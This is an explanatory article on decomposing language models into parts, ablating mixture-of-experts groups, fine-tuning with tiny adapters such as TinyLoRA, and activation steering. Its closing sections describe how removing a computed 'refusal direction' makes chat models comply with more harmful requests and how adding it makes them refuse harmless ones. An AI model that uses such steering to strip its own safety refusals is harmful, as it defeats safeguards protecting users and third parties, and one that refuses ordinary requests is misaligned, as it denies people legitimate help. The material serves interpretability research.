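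The same trick would work on a whole language model. For each training text, someone could invent a part that produces the right output, then add one last part to cancel the surplus. Every text would need only one part, but nobody would learn anything about how the model works.

The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts is enough for one input and another set for a second, keeping both sets should work for both inputs. A and B fail this requirement because together they turn 3 into 12.

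However, the test can be too strict. Suppose 50 unneeded parts each add 0.1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. (Superposition can produce such noise.) The noise cancels out, but an adversary that removes the 50 negative parts raises the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such parts as necessary, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals on a whole batch of texts. This prevents it from exploiting coincidences in a single text.

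### A small model in 10,000 parts

Their model has four layers and 67 million weights, and they trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices, six from each layer, and left out the ones that convert tokens into vectors and back. The method had room for 38,912 parts but used 9,972. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) are necessary at each token position.

The decomposition was tested by measuring the model's loss at predicting the next token with different parts left in place. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

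| Parts left in place | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover matrices | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far into its original training the model first reached the same loss. With only the parts rated above 0.5, it predicts no better than it did after 8% of its training. The drop looks smaller in terms of probability, since the typical probability of the correct token falls from 6.7% (a loss of 2.71) to 4.9% (a loss of 3.02). The two measures are consistent because language models learn most of what they know about common words early and then improve slowly. The necessary parts therefore reproduce much of the model's ordinary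 behaviour but miss much of what it learned later.

The adversary's results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, using a divergence that is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had adjusted its removals 20 times, 3.8 after 80 adjustments, and 25.3 after 160. By the usual definition, giving equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the adversary eventually made the model much worse than a blind guess. It did so without altering any part that the importance network rated as fully necessary.

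The decomposition therefore meets the third aim only in part. Whether this matters depends on how the decomposition is used. Someone who removes the parts related to biology is unlikely to choose the adversary's combination by accident. But Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still an open question how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model.

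The parts don't follow the model's division into attention heads either. Most query and key parts in the second layer have weight in all six heads, and none is confined to a single head. One query-key pair directs attention to the most recent tokens in several heads, and removing its query part sharply reduced this attention. The pair's two parts are necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Parts used this often could be a problem for the method, which separates parts largely by when the model needs them. A comment on the LessWrong post announcing the work suggests that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if they were all active on every token.

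### Six parts or 150

The choice of removal test can change the apparent size of a mechanism by a factor of 25. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that still predicts "her" when all the others are removed, and found a set of six. Four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the next position. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

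With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. They also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But they are not a complete explanation, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could bring back any of the other parts at any strength.

Searching with the adversary switched on gave a more robust set of 150 parts, although the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six parts can produce "her", but they can't counteract other parts of the model that favour different words. Similarly, in Schiffman's experiments, removing a behaviour often took more dimensions than producing it.

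The six parts did better than the complete model, which is a warning sign because a faithful account of the model should reproduce its uncertainty as well as its best guess. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier research on subnetworks has the same problem, because researchers usually searched for a small set of components without testing other combinations of removals.

### Comparison with transcoders

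A transcoder is a small network that imitates an MLP layer. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that its features predict the layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. Some transcoders imitate a single layer, while cross-layer transcoders have features that help predict the outputs of several layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with either transcoders or only the necessary parts from their own method. At first, their method raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, they had trained the transcoders to imitate each layer and their own parts to preserve the model's final output.

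When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, this advantage disappeared. In these tests, a transcoder could receive either clean inputs, taken from the original model, or altered inputs, which contain the errors of the transcoders before it. The table shows the increase in loss for single-layer transcoders:

| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
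| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders matched or beat parameter decomposition under the conditions they were trained in, but did far worse under other conditions. This suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Parameter decomposition is more stable, which makes it more useful for changing one part of a model without affecting the rest, even if its best score is lower.

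### Few parts per token, thousands in total

A model can use few parts on each input but have many parts in total. Suppose four inputs each need a different one of four parts, so their recruitment strengths are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each input uses only one part, but controlling the model across all four inputs requires four signals. Now suppose there are only two parts, and the strengths are (3, 2), (1, 4), (2, 2) and (5, 1). Every input uses both parts, but two signals are enough.

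Muscle synergies are thought to fit the second case, in which a handful of patterns covers a whole set of movements and most movements use several of them. The language model is much closer to the first case, since it uses 205 parts at a time and a different set for each token.

A rank-one part contains 1,536 numbers if it comes from an attention matrix and 3,840 if it comes from an MLP matrix. The 205 parts for one token therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the 24 matrices. All 9,972 parts contain between 15 and 38 million, so the decomposition may not shorten the description of the whole model, although it greatly shortens the description of what happens at one token.

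The total number of parts does not seem to be arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with room for half, twice and four times as many parts. By a slightly stricter count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the room available, as broad features split into narrower ones.

But the parts varied more between runs than their number did. Across runs with different random starting points, the closest matches between columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, where 1 means two columns point in the same direction. The figure was 0.52 for rows and about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to imitate single layers reached 0.81, but those trained on the final output reached 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally good ways to decompose a network. If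 so, finding a set of parts that works doesn't show that the model has one true set of modules.

The number of parts needed to control a model depends on the goal. Changing one narrow behaviour might take only a few, but steering the model across all kinds of text would take thousands, along with a way to identify which ones matter at each token. In this study, a network much larger than the model identifies them.

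### Rewriting one part by hand

The model's third layer contains six parts that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and little or not at all to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues took one of these parts and replaced its column with a multiple of the output vector for the letter "o". The row still detected emoticons, but the part now raised the score of "o", so the model tended to complete them as the surprised face ":o".

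The edit changed a column of 768 numbers and required no training. It is a good test of a module because the researchers could say in advance what the change should do, then measure its effects on other text. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable matrix to the original weights. Adapters trained on 947 examples made "o" likely while disturbing other predictions less than the hand edit did, both near the emoticons and in general text. Those trained on only ten examples disturbed other predictions less than the hand edit near emoticons but more in general text.

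Editing by hand is therefore possible but not yet the best way to change this behaviour. The comparison slightly favours the adapters, since the researchers used the decomposition to choose the adapters' training examples. But the choice of emoticons favours hand editing, because the researchers picked them after noticing that a few parts seemed to handle only emoticons. They tried only one way of rewriting the part and expect others to work better.

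Removing parts can also have selective effects. When the model had to close an angled bracket, removing two parts lowered the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.046. Its predictions shifted towards other closing symbols, such as round brackets, so it still detected that something was open. In *Exploration: Fine-Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning worked better when restricted to the one part whose label mentioned only German.

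In a May 2026 LessWrong post, Bushnaq and colleagues call the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models that people care about. That is optimistic for a method that has been tested on only 67 million weights and produces parts that the adversary can still exploit.

### Experts that aren't modules

Some large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. The experts do not necessarily divide by subject, with one group handling mathematics and another handling Arabic, so it may not be possible to remove an ability by removing a group of experts.

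Removing the experts that the router picks can have little effect on a model's loss. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports the effect of removing the seven active experts with the highest router weights from one layer at a time in OLMoE, a small open model. The loss rose by less than 0.1 for five of the six layers tested. It rose by 0.43 for the sixth, mostly because of large increases on a minority of tokens.

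Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested larger groups in Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. They chose six abilities and recorded which 16 experts in each layer the router favoured most for each one. Before removing anything, they set two conditions for calling a group a module. Its removal had to hurt its own ability more than removing 16 random experts would, and no other ability could suffer more than a third as much. The table shows the increase in loss for five of the groups:

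| Group removed | Its own ability | Worst effect elsewhere | Upper range for random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) | 0.42 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | 0.15 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.08 |

Only the Arabic group clearly met both conditions after allowing for sampling error. Spanish was borderline. Removing the mathematics experts looked selective in the table, but on actual problems it lowered scores by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Removing the code experts had a clear effect on the loss, but the model solved as many programming problems as before.

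The conclusion therefore depends on what is measured, as it did when simulated legs failed to walk normally even though the components driving them reproduced their muscle signals well. Some tests were small, with only 25 problems in the mathematics test, and the study covers one model. But the method found the separate language and task groups that earlier research had reported in another model, Qwen3, so it can detect clearer divisions where they exist. Arabic may be easy to separate because of its distinct script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and general reasoning probably share much of their computation.

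There might be more structure inside the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked individual neurons by their importance for each subject. Removing the top 10% for a subject caused large losses on that subject's tasks, while removing the same number of unimportant neurons caused small losses. This shows that the model needs those top neurons, but not that they form a module, because other subjects may need some of them too.

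### Modules built in by training

Training can make the groups of experts more independent. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model that has 14 billion weights and uses one billion of them per token. An ordinary router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token separately, so a single document can use most of them. EMO averages the router's scores over the whole document to select a pool of experts, and the router then picks each token's experts from this pool.

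Most documents stick to one subject, so experts that often appear in the same pool come to specialise in related material without anyone having to label the subjects. The pool's size varies at random from document to document, because models trained with a fixed size performed badly at any other size.

Wang, Bhagia and Min then kept only the most relevant experts for each subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO's scores fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for a standard model trained on the same data. With an eighth, EMO's scores fell by about 3 points and the standard model's by about 15. A single worked example was enough to choose suitable experts for a subject.

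The complete EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of the five sets of tests, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and 0.4 points higher on the other, although Wang, Bhagia and Min describe it as matching the standard model. These experiments show only that a group of experts can do its job alone. To show that an unwanted ability can be removed, an experiment would have to take out the group responsible and check that the model loses that ability and little else.

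Weight-sparse training forces most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, which separates the model into parts at a finer scale. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones of similar loss by pruning both kinds to the smallest circuit that could still do each of several simple tasks. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

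*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that removal tests, which replaced activations with their averages, confirmed that these circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. This result calls for some caution, because the six parts behind "her" also passed a sufficiency test and then failed an adversarial one.

This kind of modularity has greater drawbacks than EMO's. At a fixed size, a model with more zero weights has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but training takes substantially more compute than usual. Keeping the circuits interpretable has also proved difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into parts.

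## Teaching a model to reason by training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a language model's scores on mathematics problems by training only 13 numbers while its 7.6 billion weights stayed fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues had to find a suitable part of their model before they could rewrite it by hand, but this method doesn't require knowing what the model's parts do, because training sets the numbers. The result is striking evidence for the control claim, since changing so few numbers improved a complicated behaviour. However, the 13 numbers affect the model's output only through the billions of fixed weights, and other experiments suggest that the model could already do much of the mathematics.

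### Random directions and low-rank adapters

Li and colleagues asked in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) how many numbers training really has to adjust. They allowed a network's weights to move from their starting values θ₀ only along d random directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d trainable numbers. Every weight can still change, but only in the combinations that P allows. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which this kind of training finds a good solution.

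The two-finger task shows why d can be small. Suppose the fingers press with forces of (3, 3), the total must be 10, and the forces can change only by a multiple z of the random direction (2, 1). The total is then 6 + 3z, so z = 4/3 solves the task. Almost any other direction would also work, because the solutions form a line and only a direction parallel to it, (1, −1), would miss it. One number is therefore enough to meet one requirement, even with a thousand fingers. The toy problem in the 2018 paper had an intrinsic dimension of 10, and training succeeded once it had 10 random directions.

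The figure is less definite for real networks. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that estimates depend on how much loss the researcher tolerates and on the training algorithm, which may fail to find a solution even when the subspace contains one.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, also seems to need few dimensions. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that a few hundred random directions are enough. It also cites Donoway and colleagues, who closed half of the performance gap by training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters.

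The standard way to fine-tune with few parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It leaves each weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

At rank one, A is a single column and B is a single row, so the adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 8,192 numbers. The total is still large because a model has hundreds of matrices and each gets its own adapter. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, Morris and colleagues put the minimum at about 3 million trainable numbers.

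### How one number changes a whole matrix

Morris and colleagues call their method TinyLoRA. It takes the columns and rows from the model itself, so training doesn't have to find them. Singular value decomposition splits W into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, keeps the r strongest pairs and trains only a small matrix R that mixes them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

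Vᵀ measures how far an input points along each of the r input directions. R mixes these measurements, Σ scales them by the strengths of the original pairs, and U uses the results to weight the output directions. R has only r² entries, but even with r = 1 there is one number per adapted matrix. The largest Llama 3 model that Morris and colleagues discuss has 80 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so that makes 560 numbers in total.

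TinyLoRA goes lower by building R from fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Several matrices, even in different layers, can share these numbers. If all the matrices share them, a single number can adjust the whole model.

For example, suppose a matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular directions are the two coordinate axes, with strengths 3 and 1. Let the only random matrix, P₁, have rows (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.2). Multiplying each row by the corresponding strength gives (1.5, −3) and (1, 0.2). If training sets v₁ to 0.1, this one number changes all four entries of W, and W′ has rows (3.15, −0.3) and (0.1, 1.02). In a matrix with different singular directions, the same 0.1 would make a different change.

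Morris and colleagues kept the two strongest pairs in each matrix because a larger r made the results worse. They suspect that extra fixed directions make the few trainable numbers harder to optimise. Like the rank-one parts in the weight decomposition, these pairs come from the existing weights, but the method includes no test of whether the model uses them as units.

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers and therefore 196 adapted matrices. With 196 trainable numbers, each matrix can have its own. With 13, about 15 matrices presumably share each number. At 16 bits per number, the 13 take up 26 bytes, while the model takes up about 15 gigabytes. The 13 numbers slightly change how the 196 large matrices work rather than containing a method for solving equations, and the matrices still do all the computation.

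### Results on mathematics problems

The first experiments used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote four solutions to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes solutions more likely if their reward is above the average for that problem and less likely if it is below. If one solution of four is correct, the average is 0.25, so that solution becomes more likely and the other three less likely. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

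Morris and colleagues compared this with supervised training, in which the model learns to predict each token of a written solution.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Even a single number raised the score by about 4 points with reinforcement learning. Supervised training worked best with at least a million.

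The researchers then trained the model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six problem sets, including GSM8K, the more difficult MATH-500 and two from school competitions.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training every weight, and training 196 produced 87%. However, nearly two-thirds of the gain from 13 numbers came from the two competitions, which have only 70 problems in total.

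The measured gain from training 13 numbers depends heavily on the baseline. The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first table and 88.2% in the second, so the gain is 15 points over the first baseline and less than 4 over the second. Morris and colleagues took the second baseline, along with the results for full training, from an earlier study.

This problem looks worse in an independent study, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), which tested TinyLoRA on ten models in 2,098 training runs. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solved about 91% of GSM8K, and training up to 16 numbers with GRPO added at most 0.4 points. When the untrained model always chose its most likely token, it averaged 51.4% over the same six sets, slightly higher than the 50.1% Morris and colleagues reported after training 13 numbers. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because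 the two studies used different prompts and settings, and Kulkarni and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens. But much of the reported gain may have come from the model learning to respond well to a particular prompt and answer format.

The method did work on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Averaging over randomly sampled solutions to MATH-500, Kulkarni and colleagues gained 6.9 points with four numbers and 16.9 with 256, compared with 28.5 for a LoRA adapter with 81 million. With so few numbers, they could also search for good settings without gradients. They tried a setting, counted how many problems the model solved, and used a statistical model of the results to choose the next setting. With four numbers, this search gained 10.3 points, more than GRPO did, so someone who sees only the scores can find good settings.

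Other models improve less than Qwen when so few numbers are trained. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size gained at most 1.9 points from training up to four numbers. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. They acknowledge that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, which could explain the difference.

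Results vary even within the Qwen family. Training 196 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialised for mathematics, raised its average from 37.2% to 43.7%, while full training reached 59.5%. That is 29% of the gain from full training, compared with 87% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. With 392 numbers, the average rose to 52.8%. Smaller models needed more trained numbers to approach their best performance. Morris and colleagues extrapolate boldly from a few sizes of Qwen, inferring that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks.

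The reasoning experiments covered only mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot controller to adjust how high the robot carries an object.

### Why rewards need fewer numbers than solutions

Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by the amount of useful information in each kind of training. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, so four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits. A written solution contains far more information, but much of it concerns wording, layout and other choices that don't affect the answer. Supervised training doesn't separate the details that matter from the rest, so the model has to learn them all.

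When a model is trained with rewards, irrelevant details tend to cancel out, so a small adapter has less to learn. If half of the correct solutions and half of the incorrect ones begin with "First", the word has no consistent relation to the reward. A habit such as checking the units may appear more often in the correct solutions, and its effects add up over many problems.

This explains why reinforcement learning might need fewer numbers, but not why 13 are enough. Three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, with four solutions each, produce 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits. Most of the rewards must be redundant if such a small update can capture what the model learns from them.

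The comparison with supervised training also has a weakness. The supervised model learned from solutions in the dataset, so it had to imitate an unfamiliar style as well as get the answers right. Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on the model's own solutions might work differently. If it succeeded with 13 numbers when those solutions were correct, the source of the text would matter more than the amount of information in it.

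Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, directly measured how much information adapters can store, first by training them to memorise random tokens, which contain no patterns to exploit. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained number. The smallest adapter had 12,288 trained numbers. If the same rate held for only 13, they could store 26 to 44 bits, or about four to seven random two-digit codes.

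Tan and colleagues then taught a small Qwen model three-digit addition by both methods. Both raised its accuracy from 77% to about 94% or slightly higher, but supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and GRPO about 57. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can reach the same accuracy while storing less. But the adapter had 2.2 million numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that storage limited supervised training when only 13 numbers were trained.

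A small update can't memorise thousands of answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore uses TinyLoRA to prove limits on how much worse a trained model can do on new problems than on its training problems.

### Re-weighting abilities the model already has

A model might improve by learning new methods or by making more frequent use of methods it already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that only the style of its output has to change, for example towards longer solutions.

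Tan and colleagues found a reason why reinforcement learning would favour existing abilities. GRPO can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it. The researchers planted secret codes in the training data, such as 49 for a fictitious user. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model gave the correct answer in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, and it never produced any of the eight-digit codes.

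*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models, one before and one after reinforcement learning, by their most likely next token at each position. The models in each pair differed at 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's top token was outside the original model's five most likely at no more than 0.12% of positions. The differences occurred mainly where the original model was uncertain.

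Akgül and colleagues then let the untrained model write solutions but replaced its token wherever the trained model would have chosen a different one. With these replacements, it solved exactly as many problems as the trained model. This was nearly guaranteed, because replacing every disagreement produces the text the trained model would have written. In a more informative test, they inserted the trained model's choices only where the untrained model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model's performance in one pair of models, came close in another and gave substantial gains in the other two, while random replacements did not help.

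Akgül and colleagues call the effect "sparse policy selection, not capability learning" in their title, which goes further than the evidence. If training changes 2% of the tokens in a 500-token solution, it changes 10 choices. If the untrained model had a 20% chance of making each of those choices, it would make all 10 about once in ten million attempts. Every step was available to it, but in practice it would never have written that solution. It might have solved the problem in other ways, and Akgül and colleagues cite evidence that untrained models solve more problems than trained ones when both have many attempts. They also cite experiments in which reinforcement learning produced genuine gains on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

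Some of the improvement certainly does not come from new reasoning. In one test by Kulkarni and colleagues, training two numbers raised a small Qwen mathematics model's GSM8K score by 27.3 points, partly by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly. One number was enough to stop the repetition. Scores before training can also be misleadingly low. Before this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9.5% on GSM8K in the study by Sehanobish and Lovering, but 56.3% under one of the settings that Kulkarni and colleagues used. A method that raised the score from 9.5% to 56.3% might therefore have taught the model nothing about arithmetic.

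Sehanobish and Lovering tested whether the choice of numbers to train matters. They froze one of the two matrices in each LoRA adapter and trained only a small subset of the other's entries. The table shows scores after GRPO with 10,000 entries for the smaller model and 50,000 for the larger one. The chosen entries were those whose gradients, the directions in which training would push them, were most consistent across examples.

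| Model and test | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 74.6% |

Under supervised training, random entries usually did almost as well as chosen ones. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference from GRPO to the gradients. In supervised training, successive gradients point in similar directions, so most entries make steady progress. With GRPO, successive gradients are nearly perpendicular, so most entries move back and forth with little net change.

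A few random combinations succeed where 10,000 random entries fail. Sehanobish and Lovering point out that Morris and colleagues used instruction-trained models, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Kulkarni and colleagues improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with four numbers. A likelier reason is that each TinyLoRA number moves whole matrices along their strongest directions, so it collects a signal from millions of weights, while a single LoRA entry receives only a tiny share of that signal. The number of trainable parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much control they give, which depends at least as much on what each one can move.

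TinyLoRA keeps a model's strongest directions and learns new ways to mix them, much as people adapted to compatible virtual surgeries by recruiting their existing muscle synergies differently. A task that those directions cannot support would be more like an incompatible surgery. None of these papers makes this comparison, and it is loose, because people vary how they recruit a synergy from moment to moment, while the trained numbers stay the same for every token.

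### What small adapters fail to teach

New facts are the clearest example of what is hard to teach a model by training only 13 numbers. A model that has never seen a person's identification number can't produce it by combining abilities it already has, so the adapter has to store the number. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that LoRA's capacity for new knowledge is finite and grows with its rank. An adapter of 13 numbers would have room for very few facts.

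A new procedure is different, because a short rule can apply to unlimited examples. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-0.8B two spatial tasks using a rank-one adapter. The adapter had 0.09% as many trainable numbers as the model has weights, which is still several hundred thousand. In one task, the model had to work out whether a landmark was in front of, behind, or to the left or right of an observer facing a given direction. The other, StepGame, required it to combine several statements about relative positions.

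The untrained model scored 0% and 19.2%, largely because it kept writing until it reached the length limit. An existing edit to two of its matrices, designed to stop such loops, raised the scores to 22.1% and 33.7%. The adapter, trained on worked solutions, reached 100% and 98.8%. It must have taught the model more than how to finish an answer, so re-weighting that only removes a fault does not explain everything small adapters do. The worked solutions were essential, because an adapter trained only on final answers did not learn the tasks well enough to pass a preliminary test.

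But the procedure did not generalize well. An adapter trained on StepGame's five easier levels solved 42% of problems at the five harder levels. On the landmark task, adapters scored only 33% to 50% on combinations of direction and answer that were missing from their training data, even though each direction and each answer had appeared separately.

The adapters' rank-one change to each matrix was enough to teach one task almost perfectly, but it also damaged a related skill. With the loop-stopping edit, the model had correctly answered more than 90% of questions about which of two points was closer to a third. After training on the spatial tasks, it answered between 0% and 2% correctly, because it applied the StepGame method to the distance questions.

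## How many directions it takes to steer a behaviour

Morris and colleagues had to train a model to find their 13 numbers, but activation steering needs no training. A researcher records a model's activations on two contrasting sets of examples, calculates a direction that separates them, and adds or removes that direction while the model runs. One direction can be enough to make a model refuse harmless requests or keep it acting as a helpful assistant. However, several different directions often work about equally well, so success with one doesn't show that it is the part of the model responsible for the behaviour.

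### Adding and removing a direction

Suppose someone wants a model to write more formally. They collect formal and casual answers, record the activation vector h for each answer at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (mean of h for formal answers) − (mean of h for casual answers)

This difference in means is the most common steering vector. Adding a multiple of it should make the model more formal:

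h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α steers towards casual writing. Directional ablation removes the direction instead. It uses r̂, which is r scaled to a length of 1, and subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the formal answers have activations (6, 5) and (2, 7) while the casual ones have (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), so r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what each intervention does to a new activation of (2, 1).

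| Intervention | Activation | Amount along r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add r once (α = 1) | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Remove r̂ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

The casual answers average 2.2 along r̂ and the formal ones 7.2, so adding r takes a typical casual activation almost to the formal average. Removing r̂ sets the component along it to zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value and here is well below the casual average.

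*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a different weakness of adding, which is that it shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. An activation that starts at 7 would end up at 12, far beyond anything in the examples.

A difference in means also misses differences in spread. If one group's activations along some direction are −3 and 3 and the other group's are −1 and 1, both groups average 0, and the direction contributes nothing to r. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that superposition can hide useful information in this way. They pass the activations through random nonlinear functions before taking the difference in means. A simple version of this would be to take absolute values, which changes the averages in the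 example to 3 and 1.

### From one pair of prompts to a refusal direction

The first steering vectors came from very little data. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed each vector as the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used such vectors to change the sentiment of the model's text and make it less toxic. Its appendix shows the most compelling of the first three completions for each vector, so those examples don't show how reliably steering works.

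Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Any one pair of prompts also differs in ways unrelated to the behaviour, and averaging reduces this noise.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to the refusal of harmful requests, which developers train into chat models. The researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer of 100 harmful requests. They concluded that this direction is both sufficient and necessary for refusal.

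This was strong evidence for the control claim, but it did not show whether other directions would have had the same effect or whether every kind of refusal works this way.

### Counting the directions

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it. A behaviour has dimensionality t if control improves with each extra direction up to t and then levels off, both when adding the directions and when removing them. For instance, success rates of 40%, 65%, 90% and 91% with one, two, three and five directions would suggest a dimensionality of three.

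With k directions, the formula for adding becomes

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

and ablation removes everything in h that lies in the subspace of v₁ to vₖ. A response counts as a success only if the behaviour changes as intended and the text is still coherent. If 90 of 100 responses stop refusing but 30 of those 90 are gibberish, the score is 60%.

Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first is the refusal of harmful requests, which comes from safety training. The second, which they call "refusal in general contexts", occurs when the model declines a harmless request, such as a question about the difference between nuclear fission and fusion, because it has been instructed to refuse everything.

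For each kind they used 200 contrasting pairs. The safety pairs matched a harmful prompt with a harmless one, while the general pairs matched a refusal of a harmless question with a helpful answer to it. Subtracting the activations in each pair gave 200 difference vectors, from which they extracted one, two, three or five directions by three methods:

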